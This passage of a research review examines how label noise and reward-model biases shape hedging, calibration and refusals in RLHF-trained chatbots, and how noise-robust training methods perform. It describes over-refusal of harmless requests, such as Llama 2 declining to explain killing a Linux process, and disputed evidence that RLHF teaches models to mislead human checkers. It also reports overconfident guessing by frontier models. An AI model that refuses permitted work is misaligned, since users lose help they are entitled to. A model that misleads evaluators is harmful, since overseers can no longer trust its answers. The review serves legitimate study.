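| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
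| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

The judges could compare every answer with the reference, so they didn't need to use hedging as a clue to whether it was right. Hedging still made four of the five judges less likely to pass an answer, right or wrong. If a pass earned 1 point, hedging would lower the average score under Llama-3-8B by 0.47 points for right answers and 0.40 for wrong ones, so a policy would never gain by hedging. The exception, GPT-4-turbo, passed both right and wrong answers slightly more often when they were hedged, which would give a policy a small incentive to hedge everything.

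A perfect judge would show no change in either column, because the task was only to decide whether an answer was right. But a policy graded by that judge would gain nothing by hedging. The judge would reward justified doubt only if its instructions included that as a criterion, as the ActiveUltraFeedback rubric does.

The bias was smaller for answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. With GPT-4o as the judge, right answers lost 6.6 points when hedged, instead of 19.0. The bias also varied with the task. In a second part of EMBER, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. Hedging the right one lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%.

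People did much better at the question-answering task. Three groups of three annotators graded 100 answers each, in plain, emphatic or hedged form, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%. This is consistent with the slight bias in the preference datasets, because these annotators had the reference answer and judged only correctness, while preference labellers choose the answer they like better and often can't check it.

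Hedges can also change which of two chatbots a judge prefers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time when hedges were added to GPT-4o's answers. All five judges are now old, and larger models were generally less sensitive to hedges, so current judges may do better. But greater capability doesn't guarantee this, because GPT-4o's results on question answering were an exception to the trend.

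### From scores to behaviour

Fein and colleagues add a fixed prefix, which leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. Naturally hedged answers often differ in other ways, such as being vaguer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) treats vagueness as a separate bias, and produces it with a prompt that asks for a rewrite covering more topics in less detail. Vagueness can't explain a lower score for "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra", because this sentence is as specific as the answer without the prefix.

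The hedge's seven extra words could explain some of the penalty, but probably not most of it. The newer reward models penalised wordiness. On mathematics problems, Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.0% when the right answer was verbose. But the verbose answers were about 300 words longer, so seven words should have had much less effect. The OpenAssistant model rewarded long answers and still penalised the hedge.

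A single prefix can't represent every way of expressing doubt. A doctor might name the test that would settle a diagnosis, and a programmer might name the line of code to check. Reward models may score such hedges higher because they contain useful information. The questions were also short and had one correct answer, while many chatbot replies mix true and false statements. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly tested tasks with checkable answers.

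The reward models in these tests are all open models that anyone can download. The reward models behind the leading commercial chatbots could differ in either direction, because companies write their own labelling instructions. InstructGPT's instructions, for example, may have encouraged too much hedging.

Even a large penalty for hedging in a reward model's scores may not change the policy trained on them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The chatbot's average stated confidence stayed at its starting level of 0.80, although it should have risen if the penalty had carried over. Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also stayed the same.

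The chatbot became more confident only when the researchers also penalised length. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens, its average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170 and its stated confidence rose to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues argue that such a shift is expected, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models already give confident answers higher scores.

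The run without the length penalty is the most direct evidence here that a reward model's scores on test answers don't predict how tuning will change a policy. But the run used only one small policy, and the researchers measured stated confidence rather than phrases such as "I'm not sure", which could have changed separately. Tuning also can't remove many hedges from a chatbot that already rarely hedges.

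The effect also depends on the scale of the scores. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between better and worse answers was 2.8 points for AllenAI's model and 10.7 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Multiplying every score by four has the same effect on tuning as dividing the weight of the KL term, which keeps the tuned model close to the original, by four. A one-point penalty can therefore be large in one training run and trivial in another.

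### How a small tilt in the labels could become a large gap

Zhou and colleagues found that the labels only slightly favoured plain texts, by the equivalent of a score gap of 0.18. Fein and colleagues' results look far more extreme, partly because they compared plain and hedged versions of the same answer. If a reward model had learned to subtract exactly 0.18 from every hedged answer, the plain version would win every such comparison. A weak preference among labellers can therefore look absolute in a reward model. Even a fairly small penalty could cause the loss of accuracy if the reward model gave right and wrong answers nearly equal scores, as it might on hard questions.

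This can't explain the 5.9-point gap that Zhou and colleagues measured, because that gap is in the scores themselves. The gap may arise partly because the test replies were unusually short. A hedge in a long answer is a few words among hundreds, but here the whole reply was a phrase such as "I think it's". A reward model could have learned a mild penalty for a hedge in a long text and applied it far more strongly when there was nothing else to score. Some hedged phrases also resemble the start of a refusal, and labellers often dislike refusals for other reasons.

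Training could also have widened the gap. With only one label per pair, a large network can fit many of the labels individually and push the scores much further apart than the log-odds of labellers' choices.

A reward model may also have learned that hedges signal error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 64.0% of chatbots' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. If labellers cared only about correctness and chose at random when both answers were right or both were wrong, they would pick an unhedged answer over an unrelated hedged one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.49.

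A reward model that can't check answers would be correct to use this clue to compare different answers. But the clue is misleading when the policy can choose whether to hedge, because removing "I'm not sure" from a wrong answer raises its score without making it right. The clue is also weak, since 75.3% of wrong answers in the same study had no hedge.

This explanation doesn't fully fit the newer reward models, which often distinguished right answers from wrong ones but still penalised hedges on both. Fein and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate hedged answers from plain ones using the reward models' internal activations, and that most of this information lay along a single direction. This is consistent with a roughly constant penalty for hedged wording, regardless of the answer.

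The newer models may also have learned from more biased labels. When hedges cut GPT-4o's share of wins from 58.6% to 22.8%, the log-odds fell by 1.57, nearly nine times the gap of 0.18 in the older datasets. A reward model trained on verdicts like these would learn a heavy penalty without any amplification. Fein and colleagues didn't trace the penalties back to the training data, so their tests can't separate biased labels from the effects of training. Researchers would have to change the labels and retrain the reward model to separate them.

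## Experiments that corrupt the labels on purpose

In six studies published since 2024, researchers trained models on labels with a known kind or share of errors and measured the effect on win rates, accuracy or safety. When preferences were flipped at random, model quality fell steeply only above about 30% noise. None of the studies measured the effect on hedging, abstention or confident wrong answers, and most used errors with no systematic bias.

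### Flipping preferences

Much of this work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the usual tuning objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Working backwards, an answer's reward must be

r = β × log( probability now / probability at the start ) + a constant for the question.

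Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the constant. DPO puts the remaining difference into the ordinary ranking loss and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" 40% probability each. If tuning moves these to 60% and 20%, the implied score gap is ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = 1.10, which corresponds to 75% of labellers picking Canberra.

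Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and treated the preferences of a reward model with 11 billion parameters as the truth. A much smaller policy wrote pairs of answers, and the reward model chose the better one in each pair. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these choices before running DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the tuned policy beat the starting one.

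The experiments used three kinds of noise: flipping labels at random, drawing each label with a probability set by a logistic curve so that errors are more common when the two scores are close, and adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. Below 30% noise, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The tuned policy still won more than half the time at 45% noise, but not at 50%, where random flips leave no information in the labels.

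None of these kinds of noise favours one type of answer, such as fluent falsehoods. The finding that the kind of noise hardly matters therefore doesn't extend to labellers who regularly miss certain errors.

Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. Holding the policy closer to its starting point didn't help. Filtering the data to keep only pairs where the large reward model's confidence in the winner was at least 80% removed more than half the pairs, but raised win rates under the two kinds of noise that concentrate on close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which affected clear and close pairs equally often. The filter also relied on the same model that defined the correct labels, and developers don't have such a model outside an experiment.

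### A loss that undoes random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, kept all the pairs and changed the loss instead. If a fraction e of the labels flips at random, their loss for each pair is

robust loss = [ (1 − e) × L(label as given) − e × L(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2e),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. Write L₊ for the loss under the correct label and L₋ for the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − e the label is correct, and the robust loss is [(1 − e)L₊ − eL₋] / (1 − 2e). With probability e the label is wrong, and L₊ and L₋ swap places. The average is

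[ (1 − e)²L₊ − e(1 − e)L₋ + e(1 − e)L₋ − e²L₊ ] / (1 − 2e).

The two L₋ terms cancel, leaving L₊ multiplied by (1 − e)² − e². That factor equals 1 − 2e, so dividing by 1 − 2e gives L₊. On average, the robust loss on noisy labels therefore equals the ordinary loss on clean ones.

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and Canberra scores two points higher than Sydney. The ordinary loss is 0.13 under the correct label and 2.13 under the wrong one. The robust loss is −0.54 under the correct label and 2.79 under the wrong one. Averaged over the 80% of labels that are correct and the 20% that are flipped, the robust loss is 0.13, which equals the ordinary loss under the correct label. The correction also works for a reward model, because its ranking loss has the same form.

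An older method called conservative DPO adds the second term instead of subtracting it, and leaves out the division. This lowers the model's confidence in every label but doesn't correct for the flips. If everyone prefers Canberra and 10% of labels flip, the labels split 90 to 10. The robust loss recovers 100 to 0, while the conservative loss fits 82 to 18, as if more labels had flipped.

### Where the correction breaks down

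The division by 1 − 2e causes trouble as e approaches 50%. In the Canberra example, the numbers become:

| Share of labels flipped | Robust loss, correct label | Robust loss, flipped label | Data needed, compared with clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.12 | 2.38 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | −0.54 | 2.79 | 2.8 times |
| 40% | −3.87 | 6.13 | 25 times |
| 45% | −8.87 | 11.13 | 100 times |
| 49% | −48.87 | 51.13 | 2,500 times |

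Every row still averages 0.13, but only because increasingly large numbers cancel, and with limited data they cancel imperfectly. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to 1/(1 − 2e), which divides by zero when e is 50%. The data needed for the same guarantee grows with the square of that factor.

A wrong estimate e of the flip rate also does more harm at high noise. If the true flip rate is t, the robust loss behaves on average like the ordinary loss with a flip rate of (t − e)/(1 − 2e). Assuming 10% when the true rate is 15% therefore leaves about 6% noise, while assuming 40% when it is 45% leaves 25%. Real flip rates are unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values of e on held-out data.

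The method also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, which isn't true when labellers' errors favour one kind of answer. In the earlier example, labellers who missed 39% of errors picked a right answer over an abstention 95% of the time, but an abstention over a wrong answer only 60% of the time. This gave a break-even probability of 12% instead of 50%. If a developer applies the robust loss with e = 4%, the 95% rises to 99% but the 60% only to 61%. The score gaps are then 4.51 and 0.44, and the break-even probability falls to 9%. With e at 5% or more, the first gap can grow without limit, and the penalty for a wrong answer becomes negligible by comparison.

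Random flips pull the break-even probability towards 50%, so correcting for them pushes it away. The correction backfires here because the missed errors had already moved the probability away from 50%. A developer could repair the labels by using a flip rate of zero for the first kind of pair and 39% for the second, but that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

### How the correction and its rivals did

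Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss by having a small language model complete film reviews from the IMDb website. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for more positive reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs and measured the average reward after tuning:

| Training method | Clean labels | Flipped, ordinary loss | Flipped, conservative loss | Flipped, robust loss |
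|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The robust loss recovered all of the lost reward under DPO and about three-quarters of it with a separate reward model. But the test was easy, because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed pairs in which the two reviews were about equally positive.

They also trained on Anthropic's dialogues without adding noise, with e set to 10% because that gave the best results. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, the robust loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative version.

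Zhu and colleagues compared these methods with newer ones on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, after flipping 30% of the labels at random. A GPT model judged the answers:

| Method | Treatment of noise | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Conservative DPO | Softens every label | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| Robust DPO | Corrects for a known flip rate | 62.1% | 50.4% |
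| SamS | Selects which pairs to train on | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT | Weights individual tokens | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Robust DPO gained four to five points over ordinary DPO, but SamS and PORT gained more, even though the labels were flipped at random, as robust DPO assumes.

PORT, Zhu and colleagues' own method, gives less weight to a position in the text where the rejected answer's token is unusually probable compared with the chosen answer's token. With their settings, however, the weights range only from about 1.1 to 2.0, so every token counts for more than in ordinary DPO. Some of the gain could come from this overall increase.

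On Anthropic's harmlessness data, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% lowered ordinary DPO's share of safe answers from 45% to 38%, and PORT's from 56% to 53%. At 40% noise, ordinary DPO did equally badly whether the errors were random or concentrated on close calls, as Gao and colleagues also found. PORT did worse when the errors were concentrated on close calls, with a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 65.9% for random errors. Gao and colleagues' filter showed the opposite pattern, probably because it had access to the true scores.

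### Corrupting a reward model's labels

Pan and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect reward models. They labelled individual answers in the HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets as good or bad, then flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained small reward models on these labels and tested them on unflipped ones. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst.

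| Training method | Squared error, HelpSteer | Squared error, UltraFeedback | Squared error, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Correction from estimated flip rates | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Leaving out suspicious labels helped much more than correcting the loss. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM's error rose only from 0.052 to 0.057 as the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 20%. The comparison doesn't include a run on clean labels, so the total damage from noise is unclear.

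The gains were mostly smaller after policy tuning. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful content, rose from 72.7% to 74.5%. The judge counted refusals as safe, so a policy could also raise this score by refusing more often.

Pan and colleagues also tested unequal flip rates, such as marking 10% of good answers as bad and 20% of bad answers as good. SelectiveRM did about as well as with equal rates. But the flips were random among the bad answers, so most answers similar to a mislabelled one kept their correct labels. If labellers regularly miss fluent falsehoods, similar falsehoods will share the same wrong label, and none will stand out from the others. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle when noise resembles a genuine pattern.

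Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted their seven-step preference grades. Without noise, their reward model averaged 0.843 on RewardBench. When they shifted some or all of the grades by one step, it scored between 0.808 and 0.846. When they replaced 25% of the grades at random, performance matched the clean result, and at 50% the model still learned something useful.

The corruption is milder than these rates make it sound. A one-step shift never reverses a preference, although it can turn a slight preference into a tie. A random grade favours the wrong response about three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the grades reverses only about 11% of the preferences. Shifted grades could also distort the score gaps that determine the penalties, and RewardBench doesn't measure those gaps.

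### Wrong entries in answer keys

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces labellers with an answer key, which can also contain mistakes. A key with half its entries wrong still grades the other half of the questions correctly, whereas flipping half of all preference labels at random leaves nothing to learn from them.

Some researchers had concluded that this kind of training hardly needs a correct answer key. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of the accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics test of one trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reported large gains even with 40% of the rewards flipped at random.

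Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute both conclusions. They checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' supposedly wrong answers and found eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program hadn't recognised a correct answer in a different format. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and other tools, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

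They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the cleaned-up set of wrong answers as the answer key. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than with a correct key, and no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box. With random whole numbers as the key, it did worse than before training. The loss grew with the share of wrong entries, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. Wrong keys therefore do more harm than Shao and colleagues reported, but "destructive" is a strong word for the loss at low error rates.

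Zhu and Kang argue, against Lv and colleagues, that random flips are a poor model of a faulty answer key, because a wrong entry misgrades the same answer in the same way every time. This may explain why noise corrections failed in Zhu and Kang's tests. They gave one such method the true error rates, but with half the entries wrong, neither it nor four other improved algorithms gained more than 2% on all the benchmarks at once. All five remained 3.1–7.3% below ordinary training on a correct key.

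Errors that were already in a dataset also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had errors. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### The nearest evidence on confidence

Zhu and Kang also tracked policy entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy was 9% lower on average when they trained on wrong answers than on correct ones. The wrong answers came from the same base model, so the policy already tended to produce them, and it earned 149% more reward than when trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training makes the model more confident in mistakes it already tended to make.

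This suggests how bad labels could produce confident errors, but it doesn't measure those errors. Entropy covers every token in a solution, including routine algebra, so it can't show whether the model became more confident in its wrong answers in particular, or whether it would still write "I'm not sure".

Win rates and ranking accuracy can't fill this gap, because random flips can change the break-even probability without changing the order of the answers. In the earlier example with score gaps of 2 and 6, flipping 30% of the labels lowers the break-even probability from 75% to 57%. The policy then gets a higher average reward by guessing when its chance of being right is 60% or 70%, but the reward model's ranking accuracy would not change.

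## Models before and after preference training, and released models today

Researchers can see how preference training changes a model's behaviour by comparing the same model before and after it. In most published comparisons, the trained model is more confident than its accuracy justifies. Badly chosen penalties may cause some of this overconfidence, but some would appear even if every reward were correct.

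### Confidence before and after training

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and treated the probability it assigned to each letter, A to D, as its confidence in that option. The pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as large.

A perfect reward could have had the same effect. Suppose a pretrained model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%, on questions where the top answer is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions. If it is then tuned with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the top answer gets an average reward of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3, so always giving the top answer maximises the reward. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the top answer's odds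 by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises its probability from 70% to 99%.

The policy now answers correctly 70% of the time, up from 58% when it sometimes gave the alternative. But its probabilities overstate its accuracy by 29 points, because they reflect which answer earns more reward. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in their sense, because their theorem links good calibration to making things up. The GPT-4 result therefore can't show that OpenAI's reward model had the wrong penalties.

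GPT-4's post-training also combined several steps. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates such steps by comparing three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one trained by imitation, and one trained by imitation and then DPO. It measures confidence in the meaning of an answer, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

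The paper attributes this difference to the training loss. Pretraining and imitation both use a proper scoring rule for predicting text, while DPO's ranking loss is proper only for predicting labellers' picks. Model size made little difference. Even pretrained models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, as long as they answered without first reasoning step by step.

Users don't normally see these probabilities, but they do see statements of confidence in a chatbot's answers. Leng and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B, before and after PPO, and Tulu-2-7B, before and after DPO, to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the ratings varied widely before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

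Accuracy generally rose in Leng and colleagues' own PPO runs, which would make higher ratings reasonable, but ECE rose too. The ratings also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The fall in AUC is stronger evidence of a fault than the GPT-4 result, because users lose information when right and wrong answers get similar ratings.

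Preference training doesn't always raise stated confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues found with a reward model that was strongly biased against hedging.

### An attempt to cause overconfidence

Sahoo tried to damage Qwen3-8B's calibration. In training, the model gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost a point for contradicting it, and could gain up to another half a point for confident wording. Sahoo trained a control model to imitate correct answers to trivia questions, then tested all three versions on 1,000 MMLU questions.

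| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing with errors | 0.103 | 54.9% |

The paper's title refers to a "calibration collapse", but the ECE rose by only 0.006, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 38% of the time. Sahoo acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant.

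Sahoo also argues that some damage remained after the models' probabilities were adjusted with a correction fitted on 200 of the questions. On the other 800, the model rewarded for agreeing with errors had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the control. But the starting model had an ECE of 0.060 after the same correction, so the model rewarded for agreeing with errors was better calibrated than the one it started from.

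This experiment is weak evidence that such rewards are harmless. Training lasted only 750 steps, and the model resisted it. In a check before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo describes the starting model as raw pretrained weights but also credits its instruction tuning for this resistance, so it had probably already had some preference training. The test also used the probabilities of the letters A to D, which might not change even if the model's wording became more confident.

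### Hedges and made-up content

Zhou and colleagues prompted models from different training stages to answer with some expression of certainty, then compared their wording. In the GPT-3 family, the pretrained and imitation-trained versions used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the reverse. LLaMA-2's pretrained and chat versions differed in the same way, but the chat versions had gone through both imitation training and RLHF, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to RLHF in particular.

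This result can be consistent with the reward model in the same study, which scored emphatic phrases below plain statements, because the prompts asked for an expression of certainty. If a policy has to include one, an emphatic phrase scores higher than a hedge. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots questions without any added instructions, only about 5% of answers included an emphatic phrase or a hedge. With prompts that asked for certainty or for reasoning, 20% of answers contained an emphatic phrase and 14% a hedge. Claude 2 used the two at fairly similar rates, and two of the smaller models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases.

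A count of hedges can't show whether the pretrained models hedged more on answers that were likely to be wrong. If they hedged at random, RLHF removed little that users could have relied on.

InstructGPT's developers measured made-up content at each stage. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a blog post from January 2022, gives these results:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation | After RLHF |
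|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, imitation removed most of the made-up content, and RLHF brought some of it back, more than doubling the rate. That is a larger increase than one of Goldberg's readers described. RLHF also nearly doubled the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions when it answers from memory.

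The true gain on TruthfulQA was probably smaller. In their later paper, Ouyang and colleagues report that human evaluators found a "small but significant" improvement, and they thank two researchers for pointing out that automatic scoring had overstated it. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Labellers preferred the RLHF models to the imitation-trained ones, even though the RLHF models made up content more often. This could happen if labellers penalised made-up details less than they rewarded better instruction-following. That would be consistent with Hosking and colleagues' study, in which crowdworkers' quality scores fell much less for factual errors than for refusals.

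### Does RLHF teach models to mislead?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., ICLR 2025) reports that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing even when nobody intends it to. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote programs. RLHF didn't make the model more accurate, but people checking its work under a time limit accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task.

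Other researchers often cited this as an example of misleading behaviour arising from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on it, but found serious faults when they reran the code. They describe these in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2, the policy, could read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it couldn't check answers against it, but a plausible argument could still get a high score. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

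They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues write that the missing text entirely explains the original result, but one of their runs contradicts this. In that run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the step-by-step reasoning but shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text can therefore explain why the policy didn't learn to answer correctly, but the small fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the prompt.

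Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They reply that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones even if the leading laboratories can. They say they hid the story from the reward model in the task-specific version of the experiment because real evaluators don't have time to check a long article against every answer. They also see intention as a matter of degree, and accept that people may disagree about what counts as intentional. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier experiments it followed had other ways to check an answer.

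The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Labellers often can't check answers, and according to Lang and colleagues' theory, a policy can then gain by looking right. But a company training a chatbot to answer questions about a document would normally let the chatbot read it. The policy had to choose between two answers with most of the story missing, so it had little to learn except how to argue for a guess.

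The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues also leaves much of the original study untested. They retrained models in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the experiments with people. In the programming task, they found that the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest this may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to check, but they didn't retrain the model to find out. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers. Wen and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of what RLHF can do when the evaluator lacks essential information than of what it usually does.

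### Too much caution

Preference training can also make models too cautious. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra list hedging, self-doubt, refusals, long-winded answers and repeated phrases among the signs of over-optimisation in ChatGPT. Over-optimisation happens when further tuning keeps raising a policy's reward but makes its answers worse. They argue that reward models score phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, too highly, and that tuning then makes these phrases more common.

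Their example is the chat version of Llama 2, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process?" Killing a process means stopping a program, but the chatbot treated the question as one about killing a living creature.

Suppose labellers prefer refusals when a request is dangerous, and the reward model learns to add 3 points to any refusal of a request that contains "kill". If a helpful answer would otherwise score 2 points more than a refusal, the refusal wins by 1 point, even when the user is asking how to kill a Linux process. As with the flat penalty for hedging, the score depends on the wording and not on whether the situation justifies the refusal or the hedge.

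The same chatbot can refuse a harmless request and confidently state a wrong date, because labellers may favour safety refusals and dislike admissions of ignorance. A total count of refusals would combine safety refusals with admissions of ignorance.

Lambert and Calandra's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it can't show how common these faults are. It does point out that they are harder to catch because developers often take a rising reward as a sign that the policy is improving, even though reward models typically predict only 60–75% of labellers' choices correctly on new data.

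### Frontier models with a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four frontier models guess too often when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, and first asked each one without mentioning any scoring rule. The published scores imply these results, give or take a point for rounding:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
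|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than the other models. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Assuming it then answered nearly every question, about 27% of the answers it had been withholding were right, compared with 55% of those it gave without that instruction. It therefore abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong.

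Kalai and colleagues then added a scoring rule to each question. They described it as partial credit for abstaining, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the average scores per question were:

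| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models scored higher when given the rule, so they could adjust their behaviour to some extent, but not enough at higher penalties. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

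A negative score is clear evidence of overconfidence. With a penalty of 3, the break-even probability is 75%, so a model that judged its chances correctly would get at least 75% of its answers right and wouldn't score below zero on average. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, or fewer than 90% if the penalty is 9.

The consistency check improved the scores at every penalty, although each model only compared two of its own answers and received no outside information. Disagreement between the answers was therefore a useful warning of error, which the models didn't fully use when they answered only once.

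A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check. Without a stated rule, the check reduced Grok 4's wrong answers from 47% to 15%, but also its right answers from 49% to 36%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models.

Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and didn't equalise the cost of running them, so they warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison between companies. All four companies have since released newer models.

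### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", and it is roughly

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra below comes from the firm's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the others come from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

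| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The guessing rate leaves out every question a model answered correctly, so a knowledgeable model can have a high rate and still make few errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that it got 59% of the questions wrong.

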